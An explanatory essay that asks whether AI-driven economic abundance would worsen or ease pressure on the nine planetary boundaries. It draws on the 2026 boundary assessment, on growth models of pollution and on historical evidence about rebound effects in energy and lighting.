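# Will AI-driven abundance raise or lower pressure on planetary boundaries?

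## The planetary boundaries and what AI-driven abundance would mean

A planetary boundary is a proposed safe limit for one of nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, such as the climate or the movement of nutrients through soil and water. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed the boundaries in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009), and researchers have revised them several times since. By the latest count from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which Rockström now directs, humanity has exceeded seven of the nine limits.

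AI-driven abundance is a forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will do the work and that most goods and energy will become much cheaper. People could then afford much more beef, air travel and concrete. They could also afford to restore forests, clean up rivers and remove carbon dioxide (CO2) from the air. Nobody knows yet whether the extra damage would exceed the extra repair, and the answer probably differs between boundaries.

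### How a boundary works

The reference point for the planetary boundaries is the Holocene, the unusually steady period of about 11,700 years in which people took up farming and built cities. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) defines a "safe operating space" as the range of conditions in which humanity can live and prosper over the long term. Conditions outside that range are very different from any that people have known during the Holocene.

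For each process, the scientists choose one or two control variables, which are measured quantities that show the state of the process. They draw two lines on each variable's scale. The first, the boundary, marks the end of the safe space. Past it is a zone of increasing risk, which extends to the second, the high-risk line. Beyond that line, severe, irreversible damage becomes a strong possibility.

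The planetary boundary for CO2 in the air is 350 parts per million (ppm), compared with 280 ppm before the industrial revolution and a high-risk line of 450 ppm. Thompson (2026), in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, reports that the concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has now reached 426 ppm. That is about three quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line. Crossing a boundary does not by itself set off a collapse. Katherine Richardson, an Earth-system scientist at the University of Copenhagen quoted by Thompson, compares it to high blood pressure, which raises the odds of a heart attack without guaranteeing one.

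The nine processes have different causes, which matters for forecasting the effects of cheap energy. Fossil fuels do most of the harm to the climate and to the oceans, which become more acidic as they absorb part of the CO2. Farming is a leading cause of trouble at four other boundaries because farmers spread nitrogen and phosphorus (the "biogeochemical flows"), clear forest, draw water for irrigation and harvest plant growth that would otherwise feed wild species. For fresh water, though, the institute's scientists now name climate change as the dominant cause of instability. Clean power can replace coal, but crops would still need nitrogen. "Novel entities" are synthetic chemicals, plastics and other substances that did not exist before people made them. The remaining two processes concern aerosols, the fine particles that haze the air, and the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet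 light.

### Where the nine stand in 2026

The institute published its newest annual assessment, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), on 21 September 2026. More than 60 scientists worked on it. All seven crossed boundaries are at their worst levels on record, according to the institute's press release in Muser Press' *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026). Only ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade.

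The readings in the table come from *A Living Field Guide* (2026) by Globaïa, which built the report's interactive companion. According to Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), the companion uses the report's own dataset unaltered.

| Process | Control variable | 2026 reading | Boundary | High-risk line | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air | 426 ppm | 350 | 450 | Increasing risk |
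| | Radiative forcing (extra heat held near the surface) | 3.1 W/m² | 1 | 1.5 | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Share of plant growth that people take | 21% | 10% | 20% | High risk |
| | Extinctions per million species-years | 100 | 10 | 100 | High risk |
| Biogeochemical flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming | 165 Tg a year | 62 | 82 | High risk |
| | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland | 18.2 Tg a year | 6.2 | 11.2 | High risk |
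| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | No figure | 0% | None set | High risk |
| Land-system change | Forest left, as a share of original cover | 64% | 78% | 54% | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed river flow | 22.6% | 12.9% | 50% | Increasing risk |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture | 22.0% | 12.4% | 50% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface water | 2.85 | 2.86 | 2.75 | Increasing risk |
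| Aerosols | Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | Safe |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere | 285.7 Dobson units | 277 | 263 | Safe |

A teragram (Tg) is a million tonnes. Aragonite is a mineral that corals and shellfish use to build their skeletons and shells, and its saturation falls as seawater becomes more acidic. For forest, aragonite and ozone, a lower value is worse.

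Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, places four processes, each taken as a whole, in the high-risk zone: climate, biosphere integrity, biogeochemical flows and novel entities. The good news in the table is also slightly weaker than it looks, because Sangomla notes that the ozone layer's recovery has slowed and that ozone is still below its mid-twentieth-century level. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

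### Objections to the framework

Much of the damage is local, and global totals don't show where it happens. A tonne of nitrogen that washes into a bay counts the same as a tonne spread on depleted soil, where the crop takes up nearly all of it. Aerosols are the clearest example. The global value is well within the safe limit, but Globaïa gives an optical depth of 0.32 over South Asia, above the proposed regional limit of 0.25, and haze that thick is weakening the monsoon. The global variable measures the difference in aerosol levels between the hemispheres, so it would improve if the southern hemisphere became as polluted as the northern.

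The institute's scientists have responded by adding regional detail. Their 2025 edition, for example, mapped river flow and soil moisture by basin and identified the Indo-Gangetic Plain and North China as beyond safe levels. This is a good answer on measurement, but it means accepting that a world total within its limit doesn't prove that any particular place is safe. That matters if automated factories and farms end up clustered in a few regions.

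A second objection is that experts chose many of the limits rather than discovering them. No one has observed the Earth changing state at 62 Tg of nitrogen. The ocean limit of 2.86 is 80% of the estimated preindustrial saturation of 3.57, and experts chose 80% as a round number. The limit for novel entities, zero untested chemicals, is a precautionary rule.

Defenders can accept nearly all of this. Doctors also choose cut-offs for blood pressure, and the gap between the boundary and the high-risk line exists because nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. For several readings, the precise limit hardly matters. For example, the world would still be well outside the nitrogen boundary if it were doubled.

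The ocean acidification reading, by contrast, is past its limit by only 0.01. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research first counted this boundary as crossed in 2025, in the same edition of its report in which its scientists raised the limit after a better estimate of preindustrial ocean conditions. Acidification is real and getting worse, but the increase from six crossed boundaries to seven depends on that 0.01 difference.

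The yearly editions are also hard to compare. Between 2025 and 2026, the reported share of plant growth that people take fell from 30% to 21%. Forest cover rose from 59% to 64%, and its limit from 75% to 78%. People did not cut their use of plant growth by nearly a third in a year, so the scientists have almost certainly changed their methods or data. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) warns that each edition rescales its readings, so a figure can change because the science has changed.

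The figures for nitrogen, phosphorus and both kinds of fresh water are identical in the two editions, though perhaps they should have changed. The freshwater figures published in 2025 describe the years 2010 to 2019. If AI began to cut fertiliser use tomorrow, the table might not reflect it for years.

I would not lean on the count of seven, then, if "seven" is supposed to mean seven separate problems.

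The distance of each reading from its limit is better evidence than the number of boundaries crossed. Climate change and ocean acidification share one main cause, so a fall in CO2 emissions would ease both. The list of nine boundaries is also not final. In November 2026, Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the frozen parts of the planet in *Science*, and Globaïa describes these as a candidate tenth boundary.

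### Three cases of abundance

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ too widely for a single scenario to be useful. Three cases cover most of the range, each defined by how fast the world's output of goods and services grows after inflation.

- **Modest growth:** output rises about 2% a year, roughly what rich countries have managed in recent decades. AI is one more useful technology.
- **Strong growth:** output rises about 5% a year and keeps doing so. Some poorer countries have sustained this while catching up with richer ones, but the richest economies have not.
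- **Industrial explosion:** output rises 30% a year or more, because robots and AI can build more robots, factories and power plants. No large economy has ever sustained such a pace.

Official statistics do not yet show anything beyond the first case. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. This figure covers only one country and does not measure total output. Still, a large fall in the cost of most things should make it jump, and so far it has not.

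Growth is also an imperfect measure of abundance. People might take some of the gain as free time, so output would rise less than costs fell. A growth rate also doesn't show what the economy produces. Five per cent more medical advice and five per cent more cement look alike in the national accounts, but they affect a river very differently.

### The arithmetic of pressure

A simple identity separates the size of the economy from its dirtiness:

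pressure = population × output per person × environmental intensity

Environmental intensity is the pressure per unit of output, such as the kilograms of nitrogen that farmers use per thousand dollars of total economic output. The identity is true by definition, because population times output per person is total output, and total output times pressure per unit of output is pressure. It therefore predicts nothing, but it shows how far intensity must fall to offset growth in population and output per person.

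If output grows by a rate g each year, pressure stays level only if intensity, the pressure per unit of output, falls by g/(1 + g) each year. At 5% growth, that is 4.8% a year. For boundaries that people have already crossed, pressure has to fall. Bringing nitrogen from 165 Tg down to its limit of 62 Tg by 2050 means cutting the total by about 4% a year for 24 years, so intensity has to fall fast enough to both offset growth and achieve that cut.

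| Case | Output doubles in | Output in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Yearly fall in intensity to hold pressure level | Yearly fall in intensity to bring nitrogen within its limit by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest growth (2%) | 35 years | 1.6 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Strong growth (5%) | 14 years | 3.2 | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Industrial explosion (30%) | 2.6 years | About 540 | 23% | 26% |

Growth would very likely hit some physical limit before the economy reached 540 times today's size, as it does in the last row, so an industrial explosion is better thought of as a burst. Even five years of growth at 30% would multiply output by 3.7, which is more than 24 years at 5% would. Under modest growth, most of the required fall in intensity goes towards repairing past overshoot, whereas in an explosion nearly all of it goes towards offsetting the growth in output.

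The situation is less hopeless than these figures suggest, because the terms of the identity are not independent. As people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food, so nitrogen use per unit of output falls even without efforts to reduce it. The steel, electricity and land needed for new factories may not fall relative to output in the same way, especially if the economy grows by building more factories.

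The identity also describes flows, while some of the control variables are stocks. Nitrogen use is a flow, and the world would be back within the limit in the first year that farmers used 62 Tg. The CO2 concentration is a stock. It rises as long as people emit more than land and sea absorb, so even a cleaner economy can push it further from its limit every year. Getting from 426 ppm back to 350 would take emissions close to zero, and then natural sinks or machines would have to remove much of the CO2 already in the air. The 2026 assessment questions whether current models overestimate the resilience of the land sink. If they do, machines would have to remove more of the CO2. Reducing pressure later cannot bring back extinct species.

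Intensity can fall without anyone requiring it, because the cleaner method is sometimes cheaper. A farmer with good soil sensors can save money by spreading less fertiliser, and a utility will choose solar panels over coal where the panels cost less.

In other cases the damage is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people and the person responsible does not pay for it. The same farmer buys fertiliser until another bag costs more than the extra crop is worth, without counting the harm from algae that choke the bay downstream. If automated factories halve the price of fertiliser, the farmer has reason to buy more and still does not pay for the harm to the bay. Governments can make polluters pay through a tax or tradable permits, which is called externality pricing, or they can ban the harmful product, as they did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

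Abundance could strengthen the first route by making clean methods cheap, but it also makes many dirty ones cheap. Assessing its effect therefore requires evidence on whether environmental intensity falls faster than output grows, and whether anyone makes it fall where it would not fall by itself.

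## What growth theory predicts about pollution as income rises

Economists divide the effect of growth on pollution into three parts. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from a change in the mix of output, as when customers' spending shifts from steel towards software. The technique effect comes from cleaner methods within each industry. Either of the last two can lower an economy's environmental intensity. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger popularised the terms in a 1993 study of the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Brian Copeland and Scott Taylor defined them in a formal model a year later.

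Brock and Taylor (2004), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, write the total emissions E of a pollutant as

E = (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ) × Y

where Y is total output, each s is an industry's share of it, and each a is that industry's emissions per dollar. The bracket is the environmental intensity. Changes in the s terms are the composition effect and changes in the a terms are the technique effect.

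If every industry pollutes at least a little, shifting output toward cleaner industries can only delay the rise in pollution. Suppose the cleanest industry pollutes a tenth as much per dollar of output as today's average. An economy that moved entirely into that industry would cut its pollution by 90%, but pollution would return to its old level once output had grown tenfold. That takes 116 years at 2% growth, 47 years at 5% and 9 years at 30%. From then on, only cleaner production techniques can keep pollution from rising, and they have to keep getting cleaner for as long as the economy grows.

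Techniques have improved quickly where governments regulated. Between 1971 and 2001, US emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 25% on average while gross domestic product (GDP) rose by 161%, according to Brock and Taylor. Emissions per unit of GDP therefore fell by about 4% a year, which is slightly too slow to keep pollution from rising in an economy growing at 5%. This figure also overstates progress on pollution as a whole. Brock and Taylor point out that governments tend to measure a pollutant shortly before they regulate it, so the data omit neglected pollutants.

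### Stokey's model: does the value of consumption fade fast enough?

Stokey (1998), in *Are There Limits to Growth?*, offered a simple account of why pollution might rise with income and then fall. This pattern is known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Productivity is A, and society chooses how dirty its methods are, on a scale z from 0 to 1. Consumption c and pollution x are then

c = Az and x = Az^β, with β above 1.

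At z = 1 the economy produces all it can and cleans up nothing. Because β is above 1, a small cut in consumption from that point reduces pollution by a larger percentage. With β = 3, giving up 10% of potential consumption cuts pollution by 27%.

Welfare is the benefit of consumption minus a rising cost of pollution:

c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − Bx^γ/γ

B is the weight on the damage, and γ is above 1, so each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last. The important term is σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When consumption is c, one more unit is worth c^(−σ). If consumption doubles, that value falls by half when σ is 1 and by three quarters when σ is 2.

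Now imagine a planner who picks z to make welfare as high as possible. In a poor society goods are so valuable that the planner leaves z at 1, and pollution rises in step with productivity. Past some level of A, controls become worthwhile. To find what happens next, eliminate z from the first two equations, which gives the consumption available at each level of pollution:

c = A^(1−1/β) · x^(1/β)

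One more unit of pollution therefore buys c/(βx) units of consumption, each worth c^(−σ). The planner allows pollution up to the point where this benefit equals the marginal damage, Bx^(γ−1). Rearranging,

βBx^γ = c^(1−σ)

If σ is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks as income rises, so pollution must fall. If σ is exactly 1, pollution stays level. If σ is below 1, pollution rises with income indefinitely, even under the planner's optimal policy.

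As society gets richer, cutting pollution by one tonne means giving up more goods, because the economy makes more goods per tonne of pollution, but each good also matters less. If consumption doubles at unchanged pollution, the one-tonne cut means giving up twice as many goods. With σ at 2, each good is worth a quarter as much, so the loss of welfare is half as large and the planner cuts pollution further.

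The table shows the effects of a tenfold rise in productivity, starting when controls begin. It uses β = 3 and γ = 2, which are illustrative values and not estimates.

| σ | Pollution (start = 1) | Consumption (start = 1) | Share of potential output given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 63% |

Shibayama and Fraser (2012), in *Non-Homothetic Growth Models for the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, express the same condition as a balance between an income effect and a substitution effect. People want a better environment as they get richer, but cheaper goods make the environment relatively more expensive. The substitution effect is larger if people regard goods as a close substitute for nature. AI-driven abundance would strengthen both effects, so it doesn't determine which is larger.

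The assumption that σ is above 1 is open to doubt. The growth theorists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, quoted by Brock and Taylor, called it "particularly strong". The last column of the table is a bigger problem. No country devotes half of its potential output to pollution control, and rich countries have spent around 1 to 2% of GDP on it. In Stokey's model the share keeps climbing towards 100%, because cleaning up never gets easier. Using Stokey's own parameter values, Brock and Taylor found that pollution policy would cut growth in income per person from 4% a year to about 1.6%.

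### Green Solow: does clean-up technology outpace growth?

Stokey's model also can't produce the early fall in American emissions per dollar of output. *The Green Solow model* (Brock and Taylor, 2010) shows that this measure was falling for sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds for about 25 years before total emissions peaked. In Stokey's model it stays flat until controls begin. Sulphur dioxide emissions also fell from about 32 million tons in 1973 to 17 million in 2001 without a matching rise in the share of GDP spent on pollution control.

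Their alternative starts from Robert Solow's standard model of growth. An economy invests a fixed share of its output in machines and buildings. Each extra machine adds less than the last, so growth is fast while capital is scarce and then slows. Brock and Taylor add a fixed share of output for abatement (the work of cutting pollution) and an abatement technology that improves at a steady rate. In the long run,

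growth of emissions = g + n − g_A

where g is productivity growth in making goods, n is population growth and g_A is the rate of progress in abatement. Early on, rapid growth outruns g_A and pollution rises. Once growth has slowed below g_A, pollution falls. The curve turns down even though nobody tightens a law or comes to care more about the environment. In their example g is 1%, n is 2% and g_A is 5%, so emissions eventually fall by 2% a year.

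The downturn depends on growth slowing, but AI could speed growth up. If g rose from 1% to 4% in the same example, emissions would grow by 1% a year instead of shrinking by 2%. If intensity fell by about 4% a year, as it did in the American record, pollution would fall by about 2% a year under modest growth, rise by just under 1% a year under strong growth, and rise by about 25% a year in an industrial explosion. Stern (2004) found that, across countries, cleaner methods spread at every level of income, but the scale effect outweighs them where growth is rapid.

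In Solow's model, growth slows because machines multiply faster than the workers who run them. An industrial explosion would also remove this cause, because if robots can do all the work, adding machines also adds labour. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, sets out the simplest version, in which labour drops out and output is productivity times capital, Y = AK. Growth then doesn't tend to slow, and pollution may never reach its turning point unless abatement technology also improves faster.

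If AI doubled both g (the rate of technological progress in production) and g_A (the rate of technological progress in abatement) in Brock and Taylor's example, emissions would fall by 6% a year, three times as fast as before. The result depends on the gap between the two rates, which the model does not determine.

Faster growth therefore helps control pollution in one model and worsens it in the other. In Stokey's model, with σ and γ both at 2, the planner makes a cut as deep as the one nitrogen needs, from 165 Tg to 62 Tg, once incomes have grown about sevenfold. That takes 99 years at 2% growth, 40 years at 5% and under 8 years at 30%. Faster growth brings the clean-up forward because the planner tightens the rules every year. In Green Solow, the share of output spent on abatement never changes, so faster growth in goods means more pollution.

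Better abatement technology looks less reassuring in Stokey's framework than in Green Solow. Adding it to Stokey's model leaves the condition βBx^γ = c^(1−σ) unchanged while controls are in use, because it only raises the consumption available at each level of pollution. A planner with σ below 1 would use the improvement to consume more and let pollution rise. Green Solow avoids this result only because Brock and Taylor hold abatement effort fixed.

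Real governments fall between the two. Abatement spending has stayed roughly flat, as in the Green Solow model, but policy has sometimes responded sharply. Richer countries cut the lead in petrol, for example, though the decline appears only once its harm to health was well known. In the United States, neither mechanism was strong enough to stop carbon dioxide emissions from growing in the second half of the twentieth century. Emissions per unit of output fell throughout that period, but total emissions kept growing until the 2008 recession.

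### Which technologies would cheap research improve?

Both models take technical progress as given. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) make its direction depend on profit. Their economy makes its final product from a clean input and a dirty one, and researchers choose which of the two to improve. An improvement earns more in a larger market, and it is easier to build on a technology that is already advanced. Both effects favour the more advanced input. But the less advanced input is scarcer and so has a higher price, which encourages researchers to improve it instead. When the inputs are close substitutes, the first two effects outweigh the price effect, so an economy that starts with better dirty technology keeps improving it.

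A temporary policy can reverse this. Governments tax the dirty input and subsidise clean research until clean technology is ahead, after which researchers keep working on it because it is more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that if the two inputs are close enough substitutes, governments should redirect research immediately, and that doing so need not lower long-run growth. If the inputs are poor substitutes, the support has to be permanent. They also find that the switch is easier when the dirty input is made from an exhaustible resource, because its price rises as the resource runs out. Robots that made drilling and mining very cheap would weaken this effect.

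The timing of a switch to clean research matters a great deal when research is fast. Suppose dirty technology is 50% more productive than clean, and research improves whichever one it targets by 10% a year. Redirecting research to clean technology today would close the gap in just over four years. If AI raises the pace to 50% a year, closing it would take one year. But if governments wait five years at that faster pace, dirty technology would be more than eleven times as productive as clean, and closing the gap would then take six years. The economy would also have built far more dirty factories in the meantime. *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2014) stresses that a wide gap also discourages firms from starting clean research at all.

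There is good evidence that inventors respond to prices. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reviews many studies in which higher fuel or energy prices led to more innovation. But if an AI-driven boom made energy very cheap, inventors would have less reason to save it.

Clean technology is further along for some boundaries than for others. Solar power already competes with coal on cost in many places, so cheap research could widen the lead it has begun to build. Crops have no such substitute for nitrogen, and inventors have a large market for cheaper fertiliser but almost none for ways to keep nitrogen out of bays.

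### Where the assumptions could fail

Stokey's hopeful case requires someone to act on people's preferences. A firm that pays nothing for pollution has no reason to choose any z below 1, so pollution rises in step with productivity however large σ is. Shibayama and Fraser explicitly assume that governments price emissions properly. A tax can take the planner's place, and Stokey found that taxes and vouchers work better than direct regulation because they give investors the right incentives. The model doesn't cover a rich society that wants clean rivers but doesn't charge for polluting them.

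The models also assume that the environment recovers from pollution. In Brock and Taylor's simulation, nature removes 10% of the accumulated pollution each year, so half of any stock is gone in about seven years. That assumption is reasonable for smog, but carbon dioxide lasts far longer. Shibayama and Fraser find that the preference condition is stricter for pollutants that decay slowly, and their numerical experiments suggest that CO2 would probably keep accumulating. Some ecosystems don't recover at all once they shrink below a certain size, and Brock and Taylor concede that such thresholds can change the results drastically.

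New goods could stop pollution from falling even when σ is above 1. A tenth car is probably worth little, but a treatment that adds ten healthy years of life, or something nobody has invented yet, could be worth much more. If σ is 2 and consumption rises tenfold, one more unit is worth a hundredth of what it was. If new products make that unit ten times more valuable than it would otherwise have been, its value falls only to a tenth, as it would if σ were 1, and pollution stops falling. AI-driven abundance might well supply new goods at this rate, though many of them could be goods such as medicine and software that need little land or fertiliser.

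### Naudé's criticism: growth theorists neglect energy

Naudé makes the more basic complaint that growth theorists suffer from "energy blindness". Their models treat energy as one input among many, always replaceable by something else. Naudé argues that fossil fuels drove the industrial take-off and that renewables have so far added to them instead of displacing them. Wind and solar equipment requires mining, often in places rich in wildlife. Models of AI-driven growth leave out the energy that the AI would use. Naudé also points to physical limits on growth of any kind, such as the waste heat that even clean energy gives off.

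Toman notes that natural resources and the environment were essentially absent from the growth theory of the 1950s and 1960s. Later economists added them. One of Brock and Taylor's models includes an exhaustible energy source that also pollutes, and for some parameter values the economy cannot combine lasting growth with falling emissions.

Naudé's main statistic is that between 1990 and 2024, a 10% rise in world output per person went with a rise of about 9% in total world energy use. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because population growth accounts for part of the rise in total energy use. Energy use is also not itself a planetary boundary, and the damage it does depends on where the energy comes from and what people do with it.

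A growth theorist can also reply that directed technical change predicts rising fossil fuel use in a world that mostly fails to price carbon. The past therefore doesn't show what a consistent carbon price would achieve. Naudé also misreads the negative exponent in a well-known model of AI and growth, by Aghion and two co-authors, as meaning that AI and human inputs replace each other easily. It means that they are poor substitutes, so the scarcest task holds back all the rest. Energy could be such a bottleneck, and the standard equations can include it.

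Nordhaus (1992) answered earlier warnings about limits to growth by arguing that technology and markets ease shortages of resources. This works for copper, because a shortage raises the price and people look for alternatives. But no market price rises when a river is polluted, and Nordhaus recognised that legislators resist taxing pollution.

Naudé's argument is strongest on wildlife. Research on directed technical change deals almost entirely with carbon, where one source of electricity can replace another. It offers little on extinction or deforestation, where the assumption that substitutes exist is least believable.

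## What people did when energy and goods became cheaper

If a new car uses less petrol per mile, its owner may drive further, and the extra driving cancels part of the expected petrol saving. Economists call the cancelled share the rebound effect. They have studied it mostly for energy, where some records go back three centuries. AI would instead lower prices mainly by saving labour, so the energy evidence needs adjusting before it applies to AI.

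### How to measure a rebound

The direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper, such as extra driving. The indirect rebound comes from spending the money saved on something else that takes energy, such as a flight. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, define the economy-wide rebound as the net result of all these responses, including effects that work through markets. If millions of drivers need less petrol, for example, its price falls and other people buy more.

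The same formula measures all three:

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The expected saving is the energy that greater efficiency would save if nobody changed their behaviour. At a rebound of 100%, greater efficiency saves no energy. Above 100%, it increases energy use, which economists call backfire.

The direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Suppose efficiency doubles and energy is the only cost of the service, so its cost halves. If the elasticity is −0.3, people use 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much of the service. Each unit takes half the energy, so total energy use falls to 1.23 ÷ 2 = 0.62 of its original level. This is a fall of 38% instead of 50%, so the rebound is 23% of the expected saving. If the elasticity is −1.3, people use 2.46 times as much and energy use rises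 by 23%. This rise above the original level is called backfire, and it happens when the elasticity is more negative than −1.

Many direct rebounds are smaller because energy is rarely the only cost. If fuel is a fifth of the cost of driving, doubling a car's efficiency makes driving only 10% cheaper. With the same elasticity of −0.3, the rebound is about 3%.

### Coal and lamplight

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that better steam engines would exhaust Britain's coal sooner. Engines had become about ten times as efficient in less than a century. In the first sixty years of the nineteenth century, Britain's population doubled but its coal use grew more than eightfold. The earliest engines wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run them, so they burned little coal in total. Cheaper power made it worthwhile to drain deeper mines and drive whole factories.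 Scottish ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold.

Jevons applied the argument to industry and thought that coal saved in household fireplaces would mostly stay in the ground. Even for industry, the figures show only that efficiency and coal use rose together. Railways and exports were growing too, and nobody knows how much coal Britain would have burned with less efficient engines. John Maynard Keynes later called the coal argument "over-strained and exaggerated" (quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014).

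Lighting has a longer and better record. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) found that the price of artificial light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total use rose about 40,000-fold. The table gives prices in year-2000 pounds and light in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt incandescent bulb about 700. The income elasticity is the percentage rise in use when income rises by 1%.

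| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Yearly use per person (thousand lumen-hours) | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1.1 | −1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13 | −1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255 | −0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

In 1800 the average person used as much light in a year as one candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000 the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when left on all year. Until about 1900, a 1% fall in the price of light raised its use by more than 1%, so more efficient lamps increased total energy use. Since then, more efficient lamps have saved energy, but usually only about half as much as an engineer would have expected.

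Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps gave people light good enough to work, study and meet friends after dark, so demand for lighting grew very quickly. Once people were used to doing these things, they valued additional light less.

The elasticities are rough estimates. Many of the estimates of income elasticity for the 1850s and 1860s were strongly negative, and Fouquet and Pearson discarded them. They also accept that the results may be artefacts of their method. But simple arithmetic gives the same pattern. If use per person had grown in proportion both to income and to the fall in price, it would have risen about 60-fold in the nineteenth century and 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually rose about 230-fold in the nineteenth century and 50-fold in the twentieth.

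Much of the world may still be on the steep part of this curve. Fouquet and Pearson note that average income in India in 2010 was well below British income in the late nineteenth century. They cite one estimate of 50 to 200% for the lighting rebound among poor rural Indian households. Cheap goods would probably raise consumption most among poor people, who also have the most to gain from it.

### Cars and household appliances

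Modern studies are better at separating cause from coincidence because they can compare similar households that face different costs. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) reviews the most rigorous ones for rich countries, most of which imply a direct rebound of 5 to 25% for driving and household electricity. Germany is an exception at about 46%, perhaps because better public transport makes it easier for Germans to leave the car at home.

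American drivers also seem to have become less sensitive to price. The elasticity of petrol demand was between −0.21 and −0.34 in the late 1970s and between −0.03 and −0.08 in the early 2000s. That could mean people by then already drove about as much as they wanted to.

Estimates for poorer countries mostly fall between −0.1 and −0.4, close to those for rich ones. This is hard to reconcile with the history of lighting. However, Gillingham and colleagues warn that the data behind these estimates are poor, and nearly all of them cover short periods. Over decades, people can move further from work or buy a first air conditioner, so the long-run response is probably larger.

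The largest appliance study comes from Mexico, where a government programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. Davis, Fuchs and Gertler (2014), in *Cash for Coolers*, compared electricity bills before and after the replacements. A new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of the saving analysts had predicted. A new air conditioner increased electricity use, by an average of 6 kilowatt-hours a month and by more than 20 a month in summer, according to the 2012 working-paper version.

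The formula, applied mechanically, gives a rebound of about 75% for refrigerators and over 100% for air conditioners. But cheaper refrigeration doesn't lead people to keep more food cold, and Davis and colleagues conclude that heavier use mattered only for air conditioners. Many of the new refrigerators were larger or had extras such as ice dispensers. Many of the old appliances had probably stopped working properly, and a broken air conditioner uses no electricity, so part of the apparent rebound was an error in the forecast.

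As people get richer, they buy bigger and better versions of what they already own. A forecast of abundance therefore has to include purchases such as larger refrigerators, whether or not economists would call them a rebound effect.

### Whole economies

Household studies miss most of the indirect and market effects. Many economists estimate these effects with computable general equilibrium models, which are sets of equations describing an economy's industries, households and markets. The modeller raises energy efficiency, lets prices and quantities adjust, and compares energy use with a run without the efficiency improvement.

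Brockway and colleagues reviewed 21 such studies and found an average rebound of 58%. Twelve studies that used other methods averaged 71%. Results within the first group ranged from about 12% to over 200% when modellers varied their assumptions. In one British model, the rebound for electricity was 21% if the supply of workers was fixed and 47% if it could expand. Robots that could do most jobs would in effect expand the supply of workers, so estimates from today's economies may be too low for an automated one.

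The highest credible estimates of rebound come from statistical work on past data. Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021), in *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions*, modelled American energy use, output and energy prices from 1973 to 2016. They treated a fall in energy use that neither output nor prices could explain as a gain in efficiency. After four years the energy saving had disappeared, a rebound of around 100%. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, let the relationships between the variables change over time and also found a rebound close to 100%, within about three years. In the monthly data, rebound exceeded 100% in the 1990s, which is known as backfire.

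These studies depend on correctly identifying gains in efficiency. A mild winter also lowers energy use without changing output or prices, and energy use recovers the next year. A model that counted this temporary drop as an efficiency gain would show a rebound of 100%. Berner and colleagues, whose work Santetti reviews, added many more economic variables and still found rebounds of 78 to 101% for the United States and four European countries. That makes the result harder to dismiss, but the variables Santetti lists do not include the weather.

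Gillingham and colleagues argue that claims of very large rebounds are overstated. They report that most recent studies put the indirect rebound at about 5 to 15%. They suspect that when people save oil, the resulting fall in world oil prices cancels another 20 to 30% of the saving, but this price effect can never cause backfire by itself. They find the least evidence on the remaining channel, economic growth. They also object that many studies assume efficiency improvements cost nothing. A real efficiency rule may make a car or refrigerator more expensive, which leaves its buyer less to spend elsewhere.

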